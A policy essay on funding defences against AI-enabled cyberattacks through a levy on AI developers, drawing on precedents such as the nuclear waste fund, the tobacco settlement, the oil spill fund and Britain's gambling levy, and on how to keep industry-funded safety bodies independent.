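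The available loss figures don't help much in deciding how large contributions should be. CSIS collected the reported costs of well-known incidents. Colonial Pipeline paid hackers $4.4 million in 2021, the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid $19 million in 2026, and North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. CSIS thinks reported business costs are probably too low. A list of famous attacks also leaves out the many small ones, so it can't be used to calculate an average loss. The Bybit theft was about 79 times the law firm's payment, so one unusual attack can dominate a year's losses. CSIS says AI attacks could cost economies billions, but it gives no total for losses that AI has already caused.

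Counts of attacks have a similar weakness, because they don't show how many attacks AI caused. The number of nationally significant incidents handled by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre more than doubled in 2025, according to the Cabinet Office, and attackers were increasingly using automated AI systems, but some of those attacks would have happened anyway. Suppose a country would suffer 1,000 serious attacks a year without AI, at an average cost of $10 million. The extra harm is $500 million a year if AI adds 5 per cent more attacks, and $5 billion if it adds 50 per cent.

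Rare disasters make the range much wider. A 1 in 100 annual chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion a year, while a 1 in 10,000 chance is an expected loss of $100 million. A decade without a disaster is 90 per cent likely at the higher chance and 99.9 per cent likely at the lower one, so it would be only slight evidence for the lower figure. Estimates of the subsidy to American nuclear plants vary widely for much the same reason.

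A government can still make a reasonable decision without knowing the chance exactly. Suppose a $1 billion annual programme would halve the risk of that disaster. It would save $5 billion a year in expected losses if the chance is 1 in 100, but only $50 million if it is 1 in 10,000. If these are the only two possibilities, the programme is worth its cost if officials think the higher figure is at least about 19 per cent likely to be correct. They would then need to argue only about that likelihood, though experts may disagree strongly about it.

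A levy based on estimated harm can also charge developers twice. Suppose AI would cause $5 billion of harm a year without any defence, and a $1 billion programme reduces that to $2 billion. AI then costs other people $3 billion, including the cost of the programme. A $6 billion levy, covering the programme and the original $5 billion of harm, would charge developers both for preventing $3 billion of harm and for the harm prevented. If victims could recover the remaining $2 billion in court, the levy should be only $1 billion.

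### What developers can afford

The third method starts with developers' finances, so it needs reliable accounts. The best-known figures for OpenAI have been unreliable. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September. But Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, later said that its annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of that month, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The same article cites unnamed sources who said it was still $50 billion at the end of November. Annual recurring revenue and annualised revenue may not be identical measures, but a government should prefer the figure from a named executive.

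Anthropic's figures are firmer because the company went public in November and had to publish its accounts. Its filing gives annualised revenue of $81 billion at the end of October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. An earlier estimate of over $65 billion, for July, came from an unnamed source.

Annualised revenue is a projection from recent sales, so it would make more sense to base a levy on revenue that companies have already earned. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI earned $10 billion in the same quarter, a person familiar with its accounts told Bloomberg (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

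| Figures used | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | Rate that raises $1 billion | Yield of a 2.5% levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reports from unnamed sources | $70 billion | $65 billion | $135 billion | 0.74% | $3.4 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion | 0.76% | $3.3 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue × 4 | $40 billion | $68 billion | $108 billion | 0.93% | $2.7 billion |

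The newer annualised figures hardly change the total, but OpenAI's share of a $1 billion programme would fall from $519 million to $382 million, and Anthropic's would rise from $481 million to $618 million. The Straits Times reports that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so a law would need a common definition. Including the AI revenue of Google, Meta and other developers would lower the rate for everyone.

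The amount a levy raises depends on the choice of year too. A 2.5 per cent levy on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have raised $425 million in 2026, but only $35 million a year earlier, when revenue for the quarter was $1.4 billion. A levy based on the previous year's revenue would be easy to audit, but would lag far behind current revenue at a company growing that fast.

Profit is a worse guide to what developers can afford. In the third quarter, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, but a profit of $2.5 billion if share-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations are excluded, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge, yet it had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit. OpenAI reportedly made an operating loss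 of $10.9 billion that quarter (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). It would probably owe nothing under a profit-based cap like the EU's, although it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet.

These losses are partly a choice, because both companies are spending heavily on growth. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $108 million a day. Its $618 million share of a $1 billion programme would cover less than six days of that spending. Anthropic expects about $447.5 billion of its computing and infrastructure commitments to fall due before December 2030, and OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. A programme costing $1 billion a year for four years would equal about a third of 1 per cent of those combined commitments.

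Developers can fairly object that they can't pay a levy with money they have promised to a data-centre owner. A 2.5 per cent levy would also have increased Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter by about 75 per cent. That is a substantial increase, but the company already copes with changes of this size. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, more than the levy would have cost.

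Developers' income has little to do with how much society's defences need. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but the number of flaws in curl did not grow at that rate. A levy set at a fixed percentage of revenue could therefore raise far too much during a boom and too little after a crash, when hospitals would still have the same software to repair. OpenAI's revenue in November was nearly 20 per cent below its internal forecast, so a fund that relied on that forecast would have had to cut its plans.

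The government should probably set the total by the cost of a defined programme and use developers' finances only to limit what each one pays. Estimates of harm can then help it decide whether a larger programme is worthwhile. A yearly budget of $1 billion, with the rate recalculated from the latest revenue, would protect the fund from booms and crashes better than a permanent rate of 0.76 per cent.

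### Starting low and reviewing the rate

A government could start by funding work worth doing under almost any forecast. Hiring one engineer for each of the 680 open-source projects, and one for every ten of the 10,000 water companies, would cost $420 million a year, or 0.32 per cent of the two developers' annualised revenue. Even if the danger proved small, society would still have better-maintained software, and the charge would give customers little reason to switch to free models.

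Starting with low contributions is risky for defences that take years to build. A country can hire more people within months to sort security reports, but it can't train specialist engineers or build a laboratory during an emergency. The first budget should therefore include the slowest projects, even if their benefits are uncertain, and leave out work that the government could buy quickly later.

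Reviews would have to be frequent. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones at cyberattacks by roughly four to eight months, so a rate fixed for three years could become outdated several times. An annual review seems a reasonable compromise, with an extra one allowed after a major release. If the legislature fails to agree on a new rate, the existing one should continue, so that the levy can't lapse as the Superfund taxes did.

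### Automatic increases

Even an annual review may be too slow, and developers would lobby hard before each one. A law could instead set higher rates in advance and apply them when models pass independent tests. For example, with invented rates:

| Test result | Rate | Raised from $131 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No model can take over a well-defended test network | 0.3% | $393 million |
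| A closed model can do it reliably | 0.75% | $983 million |
| An open-weight model can do it reliably | 1.5% | $1,965 million |

The rate doubles at the last step because nobody can ban attackers from using an open model, so defenders have to do more. Developers could plan for the increases, and the money would start to arrive before the damage. AISI's December results for GPT-6 Astra might already trigger the middle rate, though that test has weaknesses. Because a single flawed test could cost developers hundreds of millions of dollars, the law should require repeated passes on more than one test before a higher rate applies.

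These increases could also seem unfair. If a Chinese company published a powerful open model, Anthropic and OpenAI would pay twice as much although neither had done anything new. The defences would still be needed, but it is harder to argue that American developers should pay for all of them. Taxpayers could cover the increase caused by models outside the levy's reach.

The law should also allow the rate to be reduced. If the usual time between a private report and an installed patch fell from several months to a few weeks, defenders would need less help, and the rate could fall even while models kept improving. An automatic rule that could only raise the rate would eventually charge developers for problems that had gone away.

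### Refunds if the harm does not appear

A promise of refunds might make developers more willing to accept an early charge. But the fund can't return money it has already spent on engineers' wages, so it would need a separate reserve for emergencies. Suppose developers paid $1.3 billion, with $1 billion going to defence and $300 million to the reserve. If the fund returned the reserve after five years without interest, and developers could have earned 10 per cent a year on the money, the delay would cost them about $114 million in present value. Paying interest would reduce that cost.

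It is harder to decide what counts as harm that did not appear. Five quiet years might mean that the danger was exaggerated, that the defences worked or that everyone was lucky. A fund that gave refunds after every quiet period would give them in all three cases, so it would lose money even when its defences had worked. For rare disasters, officials could learn almost nothing from five quiet years.

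A better test would look at common attacks, where evidence builds up quickly. The fund could choose at random which water companies get help in the first year and which wait until the second. If both groups suffered few break-ins, the danger was probably smaller than expected, and the fund could return part of the reserve. If only the companies without help suffered many, the programme was working, and the government would have good reason to keep it. The reserve against an engineered pandemic should stay either way, because a lack of break-ins at water companies is not evidence about the risk from pathogens.

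## Whether the money becomes defence

A levy can raise all the money it was meant to and still leave hospitals and software no safer. The government may spend the money on something else, use it to replace existing defence spending, leave it in an account, or buy something that defenders already have plenty of. In each case the levy has low additionality, meaning that it produces little defence beyond what would have been bought anyway. Decades of accounts from American schemes for nuclear waste, tobacco and oil spills give some idea of how likely these failures are.

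### Thirty-one years of nuclear waste fees

A 1982 law required the US federal government to start collecting spent fuel from nuclear plants by 1998 and bury it. In return, electricity companies paid 0.1 cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear power they sold, about $750 million a year. The only site the law now allows is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the government has never built a repository there.

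Most of the money in the US Nuclear Waste Fund has not been spent. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*, nuclear companies had paid in $21.8 billion by September 2025, and interest and other revenue had added $37.3 billion. The waste programme had spent $11.5 billion since 1983, including some taxpayers' money for military waste, and $51.4 billion remained in the fund. The programme spent $22 million in the 2025 fiscal year. In its *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), the department requests another $12 million from the fund, partly to guard and maintain the Yucca Mountain site.

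Kim Cawley of the Congressional Budget Office explained the budget rules behind this to a House subcommittee in *The Federal Government’s Responsibilities and Liabilities Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act* (2015). The government collected the fees automatically, but the department could spend them only with Congress's approval each year. Unspent fees reduced the federal deficit, by a total of $14 billion up to 2015. If Congress had later approved $100 million for the repository, all of it would have counted as new spending under the legal limits of the time, even though the companies had paid for it years before. Legislators therefore had a reason to collect the fees and leave them unspent, and in almost every year the fees exceeded the spending.

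But better budget rules wouldn't have settled where to put the waste. The Obama administration began to abandon Yucca Mountain in 2010, and Congress has provided no money to build there since. In January 2026 the department invited states to host new nuclear sites that could include waste disposal, but Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law allows, according to the Congressional Research Service.

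The companies eventually went to court to stop the fee. The law required the department to check every year whether the fee was too high or too low. The department said it couldn't tell, because the fund might end up between $2 trillion short and $4.9 trillion in surplus. Silberman (2013), in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy*, called this range "absolutely useless" and ordered the department to propose a fee of zero until it had a lawful way to assess the cost. Collection stopped on 16 May 2014 (World Nuclear News, *Zero day for US nuclear waste fee*, 2014).

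Taxpayers are now paying for the delay. Electricity companies have successfully sued the government for the cost of storing fuel it should have taken away, and the payments come from general revenue, not from the fees. The Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) puts that year's payments at $1.12 billion, about 50 times what the waste programme spent.

An AI fund would have an easier task than a nuclear waste fund in one respect, because it could hire software engineers without first getting agreement on a disposal site. But it could easily be subject to the same budget rules. A legislature that needed to reduce its deficit could charge developers $1 billion, approve $300 million of defence spending and promise to spend the rest later.

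### The tobacco settlement

In 1998 American states settled their lawsuits against the largest tobacco companies, which have paid them ever since. The states promised to spend a significant part of the money on the harm from tobacco, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. In the 2026 fiscal year they expect to collect $21.7 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes, and to spend $728.6 million, or 3.4 per cent, on preventing smoking and helping people quit. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends spending $3.3 billion, only 15 per cent of the revenue. Maine is the only state that meets its recommended level, and 17 states spend less than a tenth of theirs.

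The campaign wants states to spend more on prevention, and its figure of 3.4 per cent makes them look somewhat worse than they are, because the revenue includes ordinary tobacco taxes, which a state may have introduced to pay for schools or roads. The share can also rise without any extra spending on prevention. In 2023 it was 2.7 per cent, or $733.5 million out of $26.7 billion, according to the American Lung Association. It has risen since then because revenue fell, even though spending on prevention also fell slightly. Comparing spending with the CDC's recommendation avoids both problems, and the states spend 22 per cent of the recommended amount.

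Most state laws don't require any spending on prevention, so it has to compete with everything else in the budget. One interviewee told The Center Square that states had treated the settlement as a "cookie jar". North Dakota was an exception for a time. Voters there passed an initiative in 2008, which a campaign spokesman credited for the state's unusually serious spending on prevention (Public News Service, 2015). He said the number of high-school smokers had fallen by almost half since 2009, though smoking was also falling in the rest of the country, so the programme can't explain the whole decline. North Dakota no longer meets the CDC's recommendation, which suggests that even a decision by voters may not protect a budget for long.

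### When a levy replaces other money

Tobacco money that pays for roads is at least easy to trace. It is harder to notice when a government spends a levy on the right purpose and quietly withdraws its own money. Economists call money fungible because one dollar can take the place of another. The additional share of a levy is:

additionality = (defence spending with the levy − defence spending without it) / money the levy raises

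Suppose a government spends $400 million a year on cyber defence from general taxation. It introduces a levy that raises $300 million, reserves all of it for cyber defence, and cuts its own contribution to $150 million. Total spending rises to $450 million. Cyber defence gains only $50 million, about 17 per cent of the levy, although an auditor would find that every levy dollar went to defence. In effect, developers have paid for a $250 million tax cut or for some other programme.

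Earmarking, or reserving a charge's proceeds by law for one purpose, therefore guarantees less than it seems to. It works best where the government already spends little. If taxpayers currently give open-source maintainers $10 million a year, a $170 million levy for maintainers can displace at most $10 million of public money. The companies behind the $12.5 million of joint grants might also stop giving once the law made them pay, but at least $147.5 million would still be new. The risk of displacement is much greater when a levy funds a public agency that is already well funded. Superfund's restored taxes, for example, at first mostly replaced money from taxpayers.

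Nobody can observe what a government would have spent without the levy, so ministers can say they were planning cuts anyway, and sometimes they will be right. A law can limit the problem by requiring the government to maintain its own spending, adjusted for inflation, as a condition of using the levy. The government could still claim credit for increases it had already planned.

### The oil spill fund

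The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has done better, mainly because officials can use part of it without waiting for Congress. It pays for the government's response to a spill and compensates some of the victims. It has been funded mainly by a tax on oil, most recently 9 cents a barrel. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) reports that up to $150 million a year is available automatically. According to FEMA's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund*, the president can release the first $50 million immediately, and the fund can advance the other $100 million if needed, with a report to Congress.

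The government then tries to recover its costs from whoever spilled the oil and puts what it recovers back into the fund. Because the fund pays first, the clean-up can start before anyone has settled who is to blame. The fund can spend no more than $1.5 billion on any one spill, so one disaster can't empty it.

The tax has lapsed twice, once for more than a decade. The fund survived because it also receives interest, penalties and recovered costs, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions*. Its balance fell to $485 million in 2006 but had grown to $9.6 billion by late 2024. The tax was due to expire again at the end of 2025, and with so much money in the fund, people could reasonably argue against renewing it.

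Unlike the Nuclear Waste Fund, this reserve is meant for rare disasters, so its balance is supposed to go unspent in most years, as long as officials can use it when a tanker runs aground. But the reserve has never been tested by a very large spill that the responsible companies couldn't pay for. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, BP and the other responsible companies paid about $67 billion themselves. If a company without BP's money had caused a spill that large, the fund would have covered only a small fraction of the cost.

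Spill response is also easier than most AI defence, because the oil is visible and contractors know how to remove it. An AI fund could copy the arrangement closely for emergencies, such as an attack that takes down several hospitals. The fund couldn't rely on it for routine work like maintaining curl, because no single event would trigger the payments and there would usually be nobody to bill afterwards.

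### Finding flaws and fixing them

A fund can spend quickly and still buy the wrong thing. For open-source software, the best evidence about what defenders lack comes from Anthropic's count of the flaws its models have found. Openwall (2026), a site for security specialists, recorded the figures in May, so it is possible to see how they have changed:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
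| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of unpatched flaws nearly tripled. Over those months, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived.

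Anthropic's numbers leave out some patches because maintainers don't always announce them. Researchers usually give a project 90 days before they publish a flaw, so many of the recent reports weren't overdue. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought in June that there was "something fishy" about the data and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic has since published details of some patched flaws, but the counts are still its own. Still, the errors would have to be very large to close a gap of 149 to 23.

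Delays also occur before the patching stage. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws as real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 findings that had passed this check. It sent another 3,225 without an independent check. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of these 5,087 reports, so nearly three in ten had received no reply.

Companies that fix their own code work much faster. In May Anthropic said business customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Some of those flaws may have been easier to fix, and the company didn't say how many customers were involved. But the customers employed engineers who could change the code without asking a volunteer, which probably mattered more than having the best model.

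Other evidence supports this. Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older commercial and open-weight models, directed by software he had written, to rediscover flaws that Mythos had found. Uren (2026), in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, concludes that an expert with an old model is not far behind a novice with a new one. He also reports that Google, a large buyer of flaw reports, is cutting some of the rewards it pays people for finding flaws and now prefers reports that include a proposed patch. This probably means that Google finds repairs scarcer than discoveries.

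### Cash, staff or model access

For open-source projects, the most useful thing to fund is probably staff. Suppose a project receives 20 valid vulnerability reports a month and can fix five. If free scanning doubles the reports to 40, the project still fixes five, and its queue grows by 35 a month instead of 15. A part-time engineer who fixes another five a month would double the number of repairs.

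Cash can pay for that engineer. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch. If all of that were working time, at the $125 an hour used earlier, each fix would cost $10,000, and fixing all 4,458 outstanding flaws would cost about $45 million. The true cost is probably lower, because some of the two weeks is spent waiting and many of the flaws are minor.

Money doesn't add capacity immediately, because a new engineer has to learn the code and the existing maintainers have to find time to review the newcomer's work. Some maintainers have jobs they don't want to leave, and would rather have fewer reports than more money. The quickest way to use the money is to pay maintainers who already want to work longer hours. After that, a fund could employ engineers to stay with a group of related projects for several years, so that each project doesn't have to train someone new in every emergency.

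Model access becomes more useful once engineers are in place to use it. If a model's draft patches cut a two-week repair to two days of checking, an engineer could fix five times as many flaws. Developers therefore have a fair case for giving access alongside cash.

Small operators, such as a town's water company, are harder to judge because there is little evidence. According to Help Net Security, about 2,000 organisations, including security companies and police forces, had approval to use OpenAI's Daybreak when OpenAI announced its $1 billion programme. OpenAI hasn't said how many water companies and local governments are in its pilot. After attacks on American water systems, the teams OpenAI helped were able to find and fix flaws while the water kept running, but they had technical assistance as well as free access. The pilot also includes training and hands-on help, which suggests that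 OpenAI doesn't expect access alone to be enough.

A fund could test whether visits from an engineer help by randomly giving some water companies credits alone and others the same credits plus regular visits. If both groups had fixed about the same number of problems after six months, the visits would be a waste of money.

For many small operators, the best purchase may not involve AI. Uren thinks organisations gain more from basic security than from faster patching, because the basics give some protection against every flaw. Multi-factor authentication, for example, means a stolen password isn't enough to log in. These measures also matter more as patching deadlines shrink. In May the US government was considering giving federal agencies as little as three days, instead of three weeks, to patch flaws that attackers were already using. A water company whose only technician works one day a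 week couldn't keep to a three-day deadline, whatever AI model it had.

### Spending rules

An AI fund should be able to spend its routine budget without a new vote every year. When the nuclear waste fee stopped, even the trade association of the companies that had paid it called for a new organisation with direct access to future fees and to the $30 billion already in the fund (NEI, 2014). The oil spill fund's automatic $150 million is a useful precedent, but an AI fund would need most of its income to be available automatically, because its main work would be continuous. It could keep a separate reserve for emergencies, with a limit on spending for each one.

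If a legislature insists on an annual vote, it can tie the levy to the amount it approves, so that spending less doesn't reduce the deficit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fees already depend on how much Congress gives the agency each year. Suppose an AI levy is meant to raise $1 billion, but Congress approves only $600 million of defence. Under the nuclear waste rules, developers would still pay $1 billion and the deficit would shrink by $400 million. Under the commission's rules, developers would pay $600 million and the deficit wouldn't change. This would give developers a strong reason to lobby for a smaller programme, so it works better alongside a guaranteed minimum budget.

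The law should also specify what happens if unspent money accumulates. The nuclear companies paid for 31 years before a court stopped the fee. An AI levy could fall automatically when the unspent balance, excluding the emergency reserve, exceeded a year's budget, and rise again without a new law once the balance came down. Developers would then be less likely to pay for defences that never appeared.

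Finally, the fund should publish results that outsiders can check. The oil spill fund's managers have published its balances, forecasts and achievements, for example in the National Pollution Funds Center's *OSLTF Annual Report FY 2002-FY 2006*. A software fund has to be more careful, because a public list of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Anthropic deals with this by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text does. When it later reveals the flaw, anyone can confirm that the description hasn't changed. A hash can't prove that the flaw was serious or that anyone installed the patch, so the fund would also need independent auditors to check a sample of repairs. The most useful figures would be the number of flaws waiting for a patch, the time each repair took and the share of operators who had installed each patch.

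## Keeping industry-funded safety bodies independent

An auditor who checks a fund's repairs must be free to report that they failed, even if AI developers pay the auditor and would prefer better news. Developers could get better news without asking anyone to lie, by influencing which questions the auditor studies, whom the auditor hires and which results are published. Suppose a developer sponsored a trial that gave some water companies free access to its model and gave others nothing. The access would probably help, and the researchers could honestly report that it had. But the trial would not show whether the same money would have done more good as an engineer's wages, which is what the water companies most need to know.

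### Sponsorship bias in medicine

Sponsorship bias is the tendency of studies to favour their funders. The best measurements come from medicine, where thousands of trials use similar methods and most published reports name the funder. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

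Lundh and colleagues' 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

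The sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments and followed them up about as soundly as the other studies did, and they were better at concealing who had received which treatment. The usual checks for bias therefore don't explain the difference. One warning sign was that the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often.

A sponsor can bias an otherwise sound trial by choosing the comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another of the company's own products or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can show that a drug works without showing whether a rival's drug works better. Sponsors can also choose what to study. Of the projects the food industry sponsored, 40 per cent looked at lack of exercise as a cause of poor health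 and only 10 per cent at heavily processed food. After a study ends, researchers can leave out disappointing results or put a favourable "spin" on them, as Medical Xpress (2017) reported.

Some of the difference may be innocent, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. But sharing the cost with other funders may help. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. When industry was the only funder, 92 per cent of the results favoured the sponsor, compared with 80 per cent when others contributed. The rate was also lower for trials with no company employee among the authors, at 79 per cent compared with 91 per cent for trials that had one. Nobody assigned funders or authors at random, so these gaps may have other causes, and 80 per cent is still high. Trials that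 published their full protocol favoured the sponsor slightly more often than those that didn't, though the difference could easily be chance.

### Tobacco research and car pollution

Outside medicine, the evidence comes mostly from the histories of particular bodies. Four of them show how much the arrangements can differ:

| Body | Who appoints the leaders | Who sets the agenda | How the money arrives | Who may publish |
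|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council for Tobacco Research | Tobacco companies | Outside scientists for most grants, industry lawyers for the rest | Payments the companies chose to make | Researchers with ordinary grants |
| Health Effects Institute | A board without seats for sponsors | The institute, after consulting its sponsors | About half from the government and half from vehicle makers | The institute, whatever the result |
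| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Nuclear operators | The institute and its members | Dues from every operator | Nobody, because plant reports are confidential |
| Britain's gambling levy | The government | Public research and health bodies | A compulsory percentage of operators' income | Researchers and public bodies |

In 1954, soon after scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies founded what became the Council for Tobacco Research and promised the public an honest investigation. Respected outside scientists chose most of the grants, and recipients could publish their findings. But much of the money went to research on the basic biology of cancer and other diseases, which was useful but did little to settle whether cigarettes were killing people. Industry lawyers also selected "special projects" that bypassed the scientific board, partly to find evidence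 and friendly witnesses for lawsuits. The 1998 settlement with the states forced the companies to close the council.

Outsiders know this much because lawsuits forced the companies to release over 70 million pages of internal documents, according to *The ‘snowball effect’*. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study* uses such documents to examine another industry-funded study of exposure to secondhand smoke. It recommends that journals require researchers to disclose the sponsor's involvement as well as its funding, including any part in running the study or revising the paper. Few industries have had to open their files like this, so similar interference elsewhere could easily go unnoticed.

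The Health Effects Institute has a much better record. The EPA and the car industry set it up in 1980 to study the effects of vehicle emissions, and it still "typically receives balanced funding" from the two, according to its *HEI Sponsors*. One committee of scientists chooses the studies and a separate one reviews the results. The institute publishes every study it funds, along with the reviewers' comments.

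The Health Effects Institute's best-known test was a reanalysis of a study it hadn't funded. Harvard's Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, it found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. When the EPA used this finding to justify stricter limits on fine particles, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked the institute to arrange an independent check instead. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and gave it access to the original records. In 2000 the team reported a difference of 28 per cent, and most of the alternative explanations it tested did not account for the finding.

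That was bad news for vehicle makers, who were paying about half of the institute's budget, but good news for the EPA, which was paying most of the rest. The case therefore doesn't show what happens when both sponsors dislike a result. An AI institute could face that situation if the Treasury owned half of OpenAI, as Sanders's bill would require, because the government and the company would both lose money when a test delayed a release. Joint funding also depends on both sponsors continuing to pay. The EPA has given the institute a grant towards its plan for 2025 to 2030, according to HigherGov, but a future administration could decline to renew it.

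### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They fund it, sit on its board and lend it staff, so its formal independence seems similar to the tobacco council's, but it has been willing to criticise them.

About every two years, an INPO team spends a couple of weeks at each plant and grades it from 1 (the best) to 5. The operators' chief executives learn the grades at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the heads of all the others. They have good reason to care about each other's plants, because another serious accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country. Operators insure their plants against damage through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and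 considers the grades when setting premiums.

Peer pressure on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania evidently worked much better once a regulator had closed the plant. INPO criticised its management for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the problems extended to top management, and the company's two most senior executives left.

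INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak freely. The NRC can read them, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let it withhold its copies from a campaign group. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the grades are fair. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after 1979, but the NRC was also tightening its rules and operators were gaining experience, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO.

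AI developers might accept confidential inspections more readily than public ones and admit more to the inspectors. But they would still need a regulator able to act on the findings. They also don't yet have a mutual insurer that could charge careless members more.

### Britain's gambling levy

Until 2025 a gambling company in Britain had to give something each year to organisations that researched, prevented or treated gambling harm, but its licence didn't specify how much. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) gave two main reasons for replacing this system: many companies didn't pay their fair share, and the industry was perceived to have too much influence over where the money went. That perception reduced trust in the services and research the money supported. Gambling research also depended heavily on a few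 researchers from a narrow range of disciplines.

Since April 2025 gambling companies have paid a compulsory levy based on the previous year's gross gambling yield, which is roughly what customers bet minus what they win. Online operators pay 1.1 per cent, casinos and betting shops 0.5 per cent, and bingo halls 0.2 per cent. Some smaller categories, such as family amusement arcades, pay 0.1 per cent. An online casino that took £100 million in bets and paid out £90 million would have a yield of £10 million and owe £110,000.

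The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, more than the £90 million to £100 million ministers had expected. GambleAware, the charity that distributed most of the voluntary money, had received about £47 million in 2022–23. Half of the levy pays for treatment, 30 per cent for prevention and 20 per cent for research. The health service and the national research funding body are among the organisations that decide how to spend the money, and gambling companies have no vote.

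The levy's clearest result so far is a larger income. A minister told the UK Parliament that the levy would make spending more independent, but the first formal review isn't due until 2030, and nobody has yet compared levy-funded research with research funded the old way. Much of the new work has only just begun. Innovate UK's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* describes a centre led by four universities and funded from a research budget of £22.1 million for 2025–26.

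The change also shifted the argument about influence from the companies to the government. LabourList's opinion article *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) complained that officials had refused prevention grants, on vague grounds, to some newer charities that were independent of the industry, while older charities passed the financial checks with the help of reserves built up from years of industry donations. If that is right, donations made under the voluntary system still affected who received grants after that system had ended. In November officials added seven groups, including Gambling with Lives, a charity set up by bereaved families that is strongly critical of the industry (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). The fund's 40 organisations will now share a provisional £39.7 million (Evans, 2026, *OHID expands gambling-harm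 funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*).

An AI fund could have the same problem. The organisations with the best accounts and the most experience in 2027 will often be those that developers have already paid. A fund could reserve some of its first grants for newcomers and help them meet the financial requirements.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation pays for AI safety work and also controls OpenAI. The Foundation alone can appoint and remove the company's directors, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. Its Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to fix or delay a model, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). The Health Effects Institute, by contrast, could publish its findings but could not require anyone to act on them.

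The OpenAI Foundation supervises OpenAI, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026. If the Foundation wanted to dismiss the company's directors for putting profit first, most of its own directors would be voting to remove themselves.

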